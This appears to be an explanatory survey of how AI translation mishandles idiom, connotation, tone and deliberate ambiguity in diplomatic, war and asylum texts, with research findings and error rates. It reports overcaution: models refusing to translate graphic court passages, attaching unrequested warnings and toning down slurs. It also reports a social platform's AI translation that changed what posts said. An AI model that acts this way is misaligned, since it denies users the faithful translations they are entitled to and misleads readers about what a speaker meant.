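# Mistranslation of idiom and connotation by AI in diplomacy, conflict and asylum

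## What does a translation have to carry besides the literal meaning?

Machine translation is translation by software, either a dedicated system or a general AI model. The input is called the source text and the output is called the target text. People use it for menus and manuals, but also for political speeches, posts about wars, intercepted messages and the statements of people asking for asylum, often without anyone who reads both languages looking at the result.

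In diplomatic, conflict and asylum texts, much depends on things a dictionary can't settle, such as whether a phrase is a figure of speech, whether a word expresses condemnation, or whether a sentence is a threat. A translation can get every name, date and number right and still mislead the reader about what the speaker meant.

### Idiom, connotation, register and force

An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning a reader cannot work out from its separate words. For example, someone who offers "my two cents" is giving an opinion. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Chinese phrase 明日黄花, literally "tomorrow's yellow flower", which dates from the Song dynasty (960 to 1279) and means something out of date. The flower is the chrysanthemum, which people admired at an autumn festival and which was no longer timely the day after. If a Chinese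 official uses the phrase to describe an arms treaty, the official is calling the treaty obsolete. An English reader who gets the literal translation will be puzzled, or may even think the treaty is about to flourish.

A puzzled reader can ask what a translation means, but many mistranslated idioms fit the sentence around them and give the reader no reason to ask. In one translation that Yang and colleagues collected, an idiom for living in poverty became "I have no merits in this life", which is sensible English. In another, about a flight to Pretoria, the translation dropped the idiom for an unwelcome guest and mentioned only a snake on the plane.

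Connotation is the attitude, association or judgement that a word carries beyond what it refers to. If soldiers enter a town, the defenders leave and the soldiers stay, a reporter can write that the troops took, liberated, seized or occupied the town. "Took" is about as neutral as English gets. "Liberated" implies that the town had been in the wrong hands, "seized" that the troops used force and probably had no right to the place, and "occupied" that they are outsiders ruling somebody else's land. "Occupied" is also a term in the law of war, which gives an occupying army legal duties. Bilingual dictionaries are of limited help because one word can have several translations with different connotations. The Russian verb захватить, for example, can be "capture" or "seize" in English, and "seize" is more hostile.

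Register is how formal, polite or rough a way of speaking is. French speakers choose between *tu* and *vous*, Germans between *du* and *Sie*, and Russians between ты and вы. The familiar form signals friendship between two ministers, but it can be an insult when a police officer uses it with a stranger. English has only "you", so a translation into English loses the difference unless the translator conveys it another way, perhaps with a first name or a "sir". When translating from English, the translator has to choose a form that the source text does not specify.

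Politeness formulas cause similar trouble. *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute opinion piece in favour of human military linguists, gives the example of *taarof*, a Persian etiquette under which sellers say their goods are unworthy of payment but still expect to be paid. A visitor who relies on a literal translation could take the goods without paying and not realise this was wrong.

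That example already involves force, meaning what a speaker does by saying something, such as threatening, warning, promising, conceding or insulting. "If your ships enter the strait, some of them will not come back" is a prediction when a retired admiral says it on a talk show, but a threat when it comes from the commander of the missile batteries on the shore. The wording is identical, so a translator can tell the two apart only by knowing the speaker and the occasion. A translator who knows both can look for wording that favors the right reading or keeps both readings available, while one who has only the sentence may favor one reading without noticing.

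### Wording that diplomats leave open on purpose

Diplomats sometimes write unclear sentences on purpose, a technique they call constructive ambiguity. The phrase is usually credited to Henry Kissinger. Typically, two sides that cannot agree on one point but want a deal on the rest choose words that each can read in its own way and defend at home, so they can postpone the dispute. A government may also keep its own position vague so that an adversary cannot be sure what would provoke it.

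In the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, which closed President Nixon's visit, the United States and China used wording on Taiwan that each could interpret in its own way. *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (Nixon Foundation, 2013) reproduces the text, in which the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain there is one China, with Taiwan a part of it, and "does not challenge that position". Acknowledging that people hold a view does not mean sharing it, so Beijing could treat the sentence as a step towards its position, while Washington could answer that it had only described what Chinese people thought.

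The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 is ambiguous because its language versions differ. Ukraine was giving up the nuclear arsenal it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and its parliament wanted legally binding security guarantees in return, which Washington and Moscow resisted. The English text uses "security assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts, which have equal standing, use the words for "guarantees". The Ukrainian version also "enters into force" on signature, as a treaty would, whereas the English and Russian versions use the softer "will become applicable". In *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, Soldatenko (2023) infers that the parties probably chose the mismatch, since both languages have a closer word for "assurances" that the drafters did not use. A common alternative explanation is that Ukrainian and Russian speakers treat the two words as synonyms.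 Under either explanation, a correct English translation of the Ukrainian text will use "guarantees", which the official English text does not.

Whether negotiators should use deliberate ambiguity is disputed. Troitskiy's *When is 'Enough' Enough?* argues from cases such as the Iran nuclear deal and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine that it can help them finish negotiations. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* blames it for prolonging and finally dooming the Oslo process between Israel and the Palestinians. That choice belongs to the negotiators, so if they left a sentence open, the translator should leave it open too. Even professionals find this hard. In English, UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967 calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied" in that year's war. Because there is no "the" before "territories", diplomats have argued ever since over whether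 it means all of them. The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which reads most naturally as "from the occupied territories".

### Four generations of software

Linguists and programmers wrote the dictionaries and grammar rules for the earliest machine translation systems by hand. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a machine that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The researchers expected to solve the problem within a few years, but did not. Each rule took work to write, and rules for one language seldom worked for another. The systems translated an idiom correctly only if someone had entered it as a unit.

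Statistical systems, which IBM researchers developed from the late 1980s, dropped most of the handwritten grammar. The software counted which phrases tended to match in large collections of human translations, then picked the most probable combination for a new sentence. It also used counts of how often words and short phrases occur in the target language to make the output sound normal. Google Translate started this way in 2006. The method worked better for technical prose than for informal or literary writing.

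Neural systems took over from about 2016, when Google switched to them, according to Yao (2026) in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*. A neural network is a program with a very large number of numerical settings, which are adjusted gradually as it trains on examples. To translate, it typically processes the whole source sentence and then produces the target sentence one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. These translations were far more fluent than those from the older phrase-matching systems, but fluency also makes a wrong sentence harder to spot.

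The current generation of translation systems uses large language models, which are general AI models trained on very large amounts of text. Translation is one of many tasks they can do, and a user can ask them to keep a formal tone or explain an idiom. Google moved Translate to its Gemini models in late 2025, citing idioms and slang as the reason and "stealing my thunder" as an example. In February 2026, the app began to offer alternative translations of such phrases with advice on when each one suits, as Sheets (2026) announced in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*.

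Researchers get better results from these models by letting them try repeatedly. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team's entry in the 2026 round of WMT, a yearly translation contest. The team had language models draft a series of candidate translations for each passage, prompting them to refine the earlier attempts. Other model calls then compared every pair of candidates, and the team submitted the overall winner. They used this method in all 23 of the contest's translation directions. Models of this generation handle idiom and tone much better than the handwritten rules did, but still get them wrong often enough for researchers to measure.

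### Where people meet it

Most people encounter machine translation in an app. According to Yao, Google counts more than a billion people a month who ask it for help with translation, and about a trillion words a month. People who use an app at least know they are reading a translation.

That is becoming less certain on social platforms. In April 2026, X, formerly Twitter, switched on automatic translation by its own AI model, Grok, for all users worldwide, Social Media Today reported. Readers who prefer the original have to turn the feature off. In December 2026, Threads, owned by Meta, began testing a similar feature with American users, showing them posts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean in English. Threads already had a "translate" button, but *Threads tests automatic post translations* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that the translation now happens before the post reaches the screen. Some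 users objected that this could confuse conversations.

Governments run their own translation tools. The European Commission offers its staff and other eligible users a service called eTranslation, which delivered 890 million pages of raw output in 2025, up from 19 million in 2017 and more than any team of translators could read. In July 2026 the Commission also released its own language model for the 24 official EU languages, according to Slator (2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that NATO introduced limited AI translation between English and French in 2023. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in a speech that American diplomats can use AI to translate and digest foreign news, according to Nextgov's *Blinken spotlights role of AI in diplomacy* (2024).

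Officials also use AI translation with people whose own cases are at stake. US border agents have used Google Translate to talk with people entering and leaving the country. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains and deports people, has a real-time translation tool for immigration interviews. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the tool had been running since June 2025, although the government's public list of AI systems described it as "pre-deployment" until July 2026.

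### Three kinds of failure

The clearest failure is a translation that means something the source text did not. *¿En España, en Italia o en Francia?* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking outlet Maldita.es, describes a case on X. A post with two million views showed a supposed clash with police under a Spanish flag and the words "En España". When the fact-checkers set their account to French, the flag became French and the words became "En France". When they set it to Italian, the post placed the clash in Italy. In another case, shown in users' screenshots, a Spanish post asked readers for their opinion of Israel, and the English version gave an opinion, calling the country a resilient nation with a vibrant culture. X was translating that post correctly by the time Maldita.es tested it.

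A translation can also get the literal meaning right and the tone wrong. It might turn "liberated" into "took", a deferential request into a blunt demand, or a threat into a forecast. Social Media Today reported that early users of Grok's translations complained about this kind of error and posted examples in which it had missed the subtext of the original. Checking the facts does not catch such errors, because the translation may still be correct about who did what, where and when.

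The third failure occurs when software resolves an ambiguity without telling the reader. The translation may contain nothing that anyone would mark as a mistake. Russian has no word for "the", so software translating a Russian sentence about withdrawal from occupied territories has to produce either "territories" or "the territories". The English reader sees one clear sentence, with no sign that another was possible.

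Human translators do this too. In December 1978 the United States and China negotiated a second communiqué, to open full diplomatic relations. They worked from an English text in which Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan. The Chinese version of the first communiqué, in 1972, had translated that verb as 认识到, roughly "be aware that". The new version used 承认, which can mean "acknowledge" but is also the verb for recognising a government. In *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, a White House memo written two days after the communiqué took effect, Oksenberg (1979) admits that the negotiators in Washington never saw the Chinese text during the final talks. An American diplomat in Beijing had read it late on 15 December. According to notes by the State Department's historians, his office did not raise the matter with Washington, partly because Chinese officials had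 said that the change meant nothing and several of the office's dictionaries supported them. Oksenberg expected linguists to call the new verb a stronger acceptance of China's position, and planned to reply that the English text expressed the American view.

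## Why do translation systems flatten idiom and tone?

Translation software usually writes its output in one pass, without a separate step for checking what else a word could mean or how strong it is. The diplomats in Beijing who let 承认 pass in 1978, by contrast, had noticed the word and looked it up. In one example of machine translation from Yang and colleagues, a Chinese text described captured Russian soldiers with an idiom for extreme terror, and the English version called them "a bit terrified".

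That output alone doesn't show what went wrong. The system may never have learned how strong the idiom is, or it may have learned this and still produced a milder phrase. There are six likely causes, which overlap, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of whether a model understands an idiom, because those are easier to mark than translations.

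### Idioms have to be remembered

Readers can guess what some idioms mean from the words alone. In Urdu, a salary can be "a cumin seed in a camel's mouth", and anyone who pictures the camel will see that the pay is too low. The words in "kick the bucket" don't reveal its meaning, so a system has to treat them as one unit and have learned what the unit means. It can do this only if the idiom appeared often enough in its training text. If a lack of examples is the main problem, systems should do worst with rare idioms and with low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text to learn from.

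Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, tested the role of memory in how models understand idioms. They gave a model all but the last word of an idiom, such as "every cloud has a silver", and counted the idiom as memorised if the model supplied "lining". Then they asked the model to choose the idiom's meaning from five options. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose correctly for 86% of the Turkish idioms it had memorised and 72% of the others, compared with 96% and 90% in English. All four models did better on memorised idioms in all six languages, but they also got many of the others right, especially those whose meaning is easier to infer from the words.

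The evidence supports the prediction about low-resource languages. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give the figurative meaning of idioms without any context. GPT-5.2 was right for 98% of idioms in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, but for 84% in twelve low-resource languages and dialects, among them Kazakh, Tamil and Yoruba. Gemma-3, a smaller Google model, scored 96% and 67% on the same two groups. When the researchers added an example of the idiom in use and its meaning in English, the low-resource scores rose to 96% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for Gemma-3. A rise was to be expected because the prompt now almost contained the answer, but it does suggest that the models had mainly lacked the idioms' meanings and could apply them once they were supplied.

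The idea that rare idioms are translated worse than common ones within a well-covered language has less support. Yang and colleagues sorted Chinese idioms by how often they occur in older text, and found that rarer idioms were not consistently translated worse. On web pages, GPT-4 translated all the medium-frequency idioms well, but only 60% in each of two other groups, one more common and one rarer. Each group had only five texts, so one bad translation changes the figure by 20 percentage points. Also, an idiom that is rare in the older text may be common in the text the model trained on.

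Recognising idioms includes noticing when a phrase is meant literally. A farmer who says that a cow kicked the bucket may mean that it struck a pail. Almheiri and colleagues found the newest models surprisingly poor at this. In the high-resource languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right meaning for 99% of figurative uses but only 40% of literal ones. The test's design may explain part of that gap, because the answer options did not always fit the literal sentences. Still, native speakers scored 94% on a sample of the questions.

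### The likeliest wording can be the wrong one

Recent models tend to interpret idioms figuratively when asked what they mean, but still often translate them literally. One possible reason is how the software selects its output.

A translation model gives every possible wording a probability, and developers commonly have it output the likeliest one it can find. Take the French sentence *Le ministre a noyé le poisson*, literally "The minister drowned the fish". It means that the minister avoided a question by confusing everybody. Suppose a model's probabilities look like this (the numbers are invented):

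| English wording | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The minister drowned the fish. | literal, wrong | 0.30 |
| The minister dodged the question. | figurative, correct | 0.20 |
| The minister clouded the issue. | figurative, correct | 0.15 |
| The minister talked around the subject. | figurative, correct | 0.15 |
| All other wordings together | wrong | 0.20 |

The correct, figurative sense has 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.50 of the probability, against 0.30 for the literal one. But that 0.50 is split among three sentences, so the literal sentence about the drowned fish is the most likely single wording, and the software outputs it. If the software added up the probabilities by meaning, it would choose the figurative sense. The same thing can happen in real systems, which build a sentence piece by piece. After "The minister", the piece "drowned" has a probability of 0.30 and "dodged" has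 0.20.

This predicts that idioms with several good translations will cause more trouble than those with one standard equivalent. Both kinds are common. *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding* (2026) lists "bad apple", which has an almost word-for-word counterpart in Turkish, and "brownie points", for which Hungarian has two different idioms. These examples show that the conditions for a split vote exist, but not how often a split vote decides a translation.

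Split votes cannot fully explain why models translate idioms literally. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave models an idiom and four options in another language: the matching idiom, a word-for-word translation, an idiom that shared a word with that translation, and an idiom with the opposite meaning. The word-for-word option was a dominant source of error, especially when the target language was a low-resource one. Each meaning had only one option, so split votes could not have caused these errors.

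Developers can get around the problem by generating several candidate translations and comparing them, as the WMT26 contest entry did. This works only if the comparison method can identify good idiomatic translations, and most of the automatic scorers tested in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) gave literal translations higher scores than idiomatic ones.

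### Sentences without their surroundings

A sentence about ships in a strait can be a threat or a prediction depending on who says it, and software that receives only the sentence can't distinguish the two. Older systems usually translated each sentence separately, without information about the speaker, the audience or the preceding text. If this missing context causes errors, supplying it should improve translations, especially of expressions the system hasn't already learned.

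Context helps models understand what idioms mean. Kim and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test with an example sentence for each idiom, and every model improved. For Aya-Expanse, the model whose results they plotted, the gains were largest in Korean and Turkish, where its scores had been lowest. Almheiri and colleagues compared single sentences with short dialogues. In low-resource languages, the dialogues raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 70% to 78%. In the middle group of languages, where both models already scored about 90%, the gain was around one point. The dialogues had a small unfair advantage because the researchers wrote the answer options to fit them rather than the single sentences.

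Neither experiment changed who was speaking or to whom, which a translator needs to know to choose between *tu* and *vous*, or between a warning and a threat. If context helps with idioms, it probably helps with tone too, but the experiments didn't measure that.

### Translating through English

Very few people translate documents from Kazakh into Portuguese, so software has few examples to learn from. A common workaround is to translate the Kazakh into English and then the English into Portuguese, but this can lose whatever English does not express. For example, if a Kazakh police officer uses the familiar "you" to a detainee and the text is translated through English into German, the system must choose between *du* and *Sie*, but the English "you" does not show which form the officer used. Similarly, if a Moroccan speaker's dialect is translated into standard English, the final translation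 will probably be in a standard language too.

The evidence here is indirect. *SoT* (2025) tested models on questions in languages other than English, and one variant translated each question into English first. Translation errors carried over into later steps and made the answers worse, whether the model or an outside system did the translating. The questions were reasoning problems, so the result shows how errors accumulate but not how translation affects politeness.

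Ye and colleagues' benchmark gives a rough idea of how translating through English affects tone. It pairs idioms from different languages by comparing their English dictionary definitions, which roughly mimics error-free translation through English. Three language models then judged a sample of the pairs. On average across the language pairs, 92% of the idioms were at least partly equivalent, but only 69% were interchangeable. Most of the pairs in between meant nearly the same thing but differed in tone, intensity or use, although this group includes pairs on which the judges could not agree. For a few closely related languages, as many as 96% of the pairs were interchangeable, while the share was lower for French and Japanese. Translating through English does not explain all of these differences, since some idioms have no exact counterpart in the other language.

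### The pull towards standard language

A model learns from text by a huge number of people, and by default it tends to write in a style common to all of them. A fisherman's complaint and a judge's can therefore both sound like a newspaper in translation. If this explanation is right, systems should struggle with dialect and informal writing, and their translations should be blander than the originals.

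Informal source text does make idioms harder to translate. Khan and Akter (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms*, asked models to translate 2,000 Urdu sentences into natural English that kept the cultural meaning. They tested the sentences in the usual script and again in Roman letters, which many people use in chats and which have no standard spelling for Urdu. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the translations scored 0.72 from the usual script and 0.57 from Roman letters. Yang and colleagues similarly found better idiom translations for news than for web pages and social media.

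Models can also fail to write in a dialect at all. When Almheiri and colleagues had GPT-5 draft dialogues in Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau (a language of western Sumatra) and Yoruba, native speakers had to rewrite nearly all of the text. A model with this limitation could hardly preserve a speaker's dialect, even if the user asked it to. These results could reflect a pull towards standard language or simply a lack of training text. To distinguish between the two, researchers would need to test whether a model that can write a dialect well still drops it.

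### Models trained to be inoffensive

Developers train chat models to avoid offensive output. A translator has to repeat what somebody else said, including insults and threats, so this training could lead a model to refuse to translate, add a warning or tone the text down. Few tests from 2025 and 2026 cover this in translation, and those that do provide much stronger evidence of refusals and warnings than of toned-down text.

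The clearest evidence of toning down comes from paraphrase within English. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase more than 23,000 sentences containing slurs and slang, without any instruction about style. A greeting with a homophobic slur became "Hello, individual". Linguists rated a sample on a four-step scale of polite, informal, derogatory and taboo. On average, taboo sentences moved 1.7 steps towards polite, derogatory ones 0.87 and informal ones only 0.38, which the researchers count as negligible. A general pull towards standard language should have shifted the harmless slang too, so training against offence looks like the more likely cause. But the study tested only one small model, and a paraphraser has more freedom to change the wording than a translator.

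The most direct test of translation itself is *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The Swiss Federal Supreme Court lets its staff draft translations with language models, and criminal cases contain graphic descriptions of sexual and violent offences. The researchers took 100 such passages from public rulings and had five models translate and summarise them in German, French, Italian and English. Two models refused 6% to 7% of translation requests. Google's Gemma 4 hardly ever refused, but it attached a warning to 27% of its translations, and to 41% of those into English. The Chinese model Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings.

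The same researchers also had language models check the translations for softened details. These judges flagged almost none in the translations by Llama 3.3, one of the two models that refused, but their agreement with each other was barely above chance, so the researchers set the measure aside. When the researchers altered Llama to stop its refusals, the accuracy and tone of its translations did not improve. Some improvement might have been expected if the training behind the refusals had also been softening the text. The evidence is weak, though, because the change removed only one part of what safety training does.

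*Translate, then Detect* (2025) also reports that a safety-trained model refused to translate some abusive text, and that further training on translation made such refusals rarer. *MultiSlav* (2025), which tested models that are now old, gives an example closer to war reporting. The sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish, but the request for a Czech translation triggered a content filter.

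There is some evidence against the worry that translation systems soften text. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes translation systems for 1,600 languages and concludes that they and two existing systems largely keep the offensiveness of the source text. However, offensiveness was judged by an automatic classifier, and the test was mainly meant to detect offence that translation adds.

A model may also mistranslate an insult because it misjudges how severe it is. Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, asked five models to rate the severity of 100 Bangla insults from 1 to 5. Native speakers gave an average of 3.0 and the models 3.9. The models tended to overrate mild slang, by four points in the worst case, and underrated some threats by two. The test didn't involve translation, but if the same misjudgement carries over, a model could make a teasing remark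 sound vicious and a real threat sound milder than it was.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that current techniques for removing offensive language can also suppress legitimate dialect and the mixing of languages. That would strengthen the tendency towards standard language.

### What large language models improved

Marmonier and colleagues note that a researcher in 1952 cited idioms as proof that machine translation was impossible. Guides for academic users later advised removing idioms from a text before translating it. Large language models handle idioms better than earlier systems did. Marmonier and colleagues attribute this to the size of the models and of their training text, which lets the models store many more fixed expressions.

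In Khan and Akter's test, language models such as Gemini-3 beat dedicated translation systems on Urdu idioms in both scripts, and by a wider margin when the Urdu was in Roman letters. The comparison may slightly favor the language models because the reference translations began as GPT-5 drafts, though bilingual reviewers corrected every one.

A language model can also process a whole conversation, which solves much of the context problem, but a tool that sends it only one post at a time gets little benefit from this.

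Users can also improve a translation by changing the prompt. Khan and Akter raised the score for Urdu in its usual script from 0.66 to 0.72 by asking for natural expressions and the cultural meaning instead of a plain translation. Kim and colleagues picked Korean and Turkish idioms that two models had misunderstood, and the English translations improved when the prompt included a meaning checked by native speakers.

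Users can also ask a system to preserve tone. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) used a prompt that told the model to keep slang, vulgarity, sarcasm and aggression when translating English tweets into Polish. Such instructions can exaggerate the tone, as in the prompt's sample translation, which turns "smh" ("shaking my head") into a Polish swear word.

Sometimes explaining an idiom is better than translating it. *CLIX* (2025) proposes that models explain idioms in the reader's language, since a direct translation often needs an equivalent idiom, which may not exist. For an analyst reading a minister's speech, "an idiom for avoiding the question by confusing people" is more useful than a literal translation about a drowned fish or a fluent English phrase that hides the translation choice. However, an explanation is longer, and an analyst who doesn't know that the source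 text contains an idiom won't think to ask for one.

### Does it help to reason before translating?

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which has helped greatly in mathematics and programming. This should help with translation too, since a model could note that a phrase is an idiom, recall its meaning and weigh several translations.

Letting a model reason before it translates mostly doesn't improve its results on ordinary translation tests. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 translate from English into nine languages with reasoning on and off. All four scored lower on average with reasoning on. On a 100-point scale, Claude 4 Opus scored only 0.3 points lower and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.8 points lower. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*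 (2025) found about the same quality with and without reasoning.

Rajaee and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that a model typically cut the text into segments and translated each one without considering alternatives. As a rough measure, they counted signal words such as "wait" and "alternatively". DeepSeek-R1 used one in about a tenth of the texts, and Claude 4 Opus almost never did. So the models rarely considered alternatives, the one step that would recover a correct meaning from a split vote.

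Letting a model reason for longer does not solve the problem. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) found that general models gained slightly from a short stretch of reasoning and almost nothing from more. When they inserted the word "wait" to keep a model reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, 55 of 64 quality scores fell.

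Reasoning gives better results with idioms alone. In Ye and colleagues' four-option test, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 54% to 63%. Kim and colleagues found that a model with built-in reasoning did better in all six languages when it used that reasoning. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step improved results in Korean and Turkish but worsened them in English, German, Chinese and Arabic.

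These findings are compatible. Ordinary test texts may contain few idioms, so translating idioms better would barely raise the average score. Picking the right meaning from a list is also easier than writing a sentence that conveys it. And the automatic scorer that Rajaee and colleagues used is one of those that do not reliably rate idiomatic translations above literal ones, so their test could have missed an improvement in idioms or even recorded it as a decline.

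Reasoning seems to help most when the model has something specific to work on. Li and colleagues got steady gains from models trained to translate metaphors, but only on similar text. They also found that extra reasoning helped most mid-sized general models when they revised their own drafts. Rajaee and colleagues trained a model on examples that start with a rough draft, then correct the meaning, then improve the style, and its translations got significantly better.

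## How often do current systems get idioms and tone wrong?

GPT-4 mistranslated 28 of 100 Chinese idioms in a study by Yang and colleagues, and no other system in the study did better. Later tests cover newer models, but most don't measure an error rate on ordinary text. Tone is harder to measure than idiom, and there is less evidence on it.

### Nine systems and 900 translations

Yang and colleagues collected Chinese texts containing idioms from news sites, web pages, Wikipedia and the social network Weibo. They chose recent texts, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Nine systems each translated 25 texts from each source, 100 in all. The systems included GPT-4, GPT-4o, Google Translate and several versions of Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

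Three native Chinese speakers with fluent English judged every translation. They marked the words that translated the idiom, then either accepted them or chose one of seven error types: wrong meaning, literal translation, partial translation, omission, unnatural phrasing, addition or repetition. They also rated how badly each error affected the sentence.

Of the 900 translations, 452 contained errors. Wrong meanings were the most common (128), followed by partial translations (105), literal translations (90) and omissions (74). Weak systems made many of these errors. The older model mT0, for example, left out at least 40% of the idioms in the Wikipedia texts.

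The judges accepted more than 80% of the news translations by the better systems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but about 60% of their social media translations and about 50% of their web page translations. They rated only 6% of GPT-4's errors as minor.

Judging idioms is partly a matter of opinion. When the researchers compared a sample of 100 judgements with their own, the type of error matched in 66% of cases. For example, a system translated a Chinese idiom for faked feelings and intentions as "false", which a judge could call either wrong or partial. Disagreements about the type of error don't change the total number of errors, unlike disagreements about whether a translation is good enough.

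### How much 100 texts can show

Another 100 texts picked in the same way would probably not have produced exactly 28 errors. The standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 100), or about 4.5 percentage points, so two standard errors in each direction give a range of about 19% to 37%. A formula better suited to small samples gives 20% to 38%. GPT-4's true error rate on such texts could plausibly have been one idiom in five or more than one in three.

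The results for each kind of source are even less certain, because each rests on 25 texts. The gap of about 30 points between news and web pages could be as small as 5 points or as large as 55. It is probably real, since it appeared with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which translated different texts. The five older systems translated texts from 2023 and the four newer ones translated texts from 2024, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o was better than GPT-4.

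These ranges account for chance in drawing the sample but not for how the researchers designed it. Every text contained an idiom, so 28% is the share of idioms that GPT-4 got wrong. The share of all sentences with a mistranslated idiom would be much lower. The researchers also drew equal numbers of texts from each band of idiom frequency, which gave rare idioms more weight than they have in normal writing.

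A longer document is more likely to contain at least one mistranslated idiom. If a speech contains five idioms and the software has a 28% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.72⁵, or 81%. Even with an error rate of 5% per idiom, it would be 23%.

### What newer models can do

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and models have improved a lot since. The multiple-choice test by Ye and colleagues included several later models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the matching idiom from four options in 65% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 51%, and the small model Ministral-8B got 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

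A translator can usually convey an idiom's meaning in plain words without finding a matching idiom, so a score of 65% here does not mean that Gemini would mistranslate 35% of idioms in a text. The answer key is also imperfect, as language models rejected about 8% of the pairs in a sample they checked.

Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment that comes closer to translation. A model saw an idiom and had to write a matching one in another language, either with or without an English definition to help it. Two people then sorted 378 usable answers from Qwen3-8B, another small model:

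| What the model wrote | Without a definition | With a definition |
|---|---|---|
| A matching idiom | 53 | 123 |
| The right meaning, but not an idiom | 40 | 30 |
| A word-for-word translation | 60 | 6 |
| Some other wrong meaning | 36 | 30 |
| Total | 189 | 189 |

If answers in plain words count as correct, the model conveyed the meaning in 49% of cases without the definition and 81% with it. With the definition, almost all word-for-word translations disappeared. The idioms appeared without surrounding sentences, so the model had less context than it would in a real text.

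Whether the target language has a similar idiom also matters. Gasparovic, Brala Vukanovic and Brkic Bakaric (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of AI-Generated Idiom Translations*, had ChatGPT translate 72 English idioms into Croatian and 72 Croatian idioms into English. Each set was split evenly among idioms with a complete equivalent in the other language, a partial equivalent and no equivalent. ChatGPT translated each idiom alone, in a passage from the web and in a sentence the researchers wrote. Accuracy generally fell as the equivalents got weaker. The researchers repeated the test six months later and concluded that translation tools need continuous monitoring. OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT at any time, so the results may not apply to later versions.

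Khan and Akter tested Gemini-3 on Urdu idioms. On their automatic scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.77 for idioms in the usual Urdu script and 0.70 for idioms in Roman letters, the best result in each. The scores are useful for ranking systems but can't be converted into a number of mistakes.

The human ratings in the Urdu study have a different problem, which is that fluent English can raise the score of a translation with the wrong meaning. Three Urdu speakers rated translations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and cultural fit, and the researchers averaged the ratings across these criteria. One system translated the idiom for a tiny amount literally, as "Cumin in a camel's mouth". It got 1 for accuracy and 1 for cultural fit, but a 4 for fluency raised its average from 1 to 2.

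*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, which has no standard spelling and little digital text. One of the idioms is "there is dough in his belly", said of someone who is evasive or hiding something. Closed models, whose developers don't release them for download, translated best. Putting the expression in a sentence helped only some models. The systems also had to choose between a literal and a figurative translation, and success at choosing did not reliably go with success at translating, which is a reason for caution about all the multiple-choice results.

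The Darija test may be easier for the models than real conversation would be. The researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to suggest idioms, then had people correct the list and add to it. Expressions that neither model could produce had to come from these human additions or from an existing collection of proverbs, which supplied 43% of the isolated expressions.

### Why people have to do the counting

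Human judges are slow and expensive, so most large tests use automatic scores. Yang and colleagues measured how well eight automatic scorers agreed with their human judges, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The highest correlation was 0.39 for ratings of the whole translation and 0.48 for ratings of the idiom alone. When comparing a good and a bad translation of the same text, even the better scorers gave the bad one a higher score more than a fifth of the time.

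Khan and Akter found much closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.85 between human ratings and COMET scores for Gemini-3's translations. This is probably because their sentences were short. The sentences averaged ten words and the idioms seven, so each sentence's score mostly reflected how well the idiom was translated. In a longer text, one wrong phrase changes the score very little.

*Beyond Literal Mapping* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic translation scorers on slang, cultural references, poetry and literature in Chinese and English, using 7,530 human scores for translations by ten systems. Among dedicated scorers, the best with a reference translation for comparison reached 69 out of 100 on a combined measure of agreement with people, and the best without one reached 43. A language model acting as judge reached 77 without a reference, but it had trouble with recent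 slang that wasn't in its training data.

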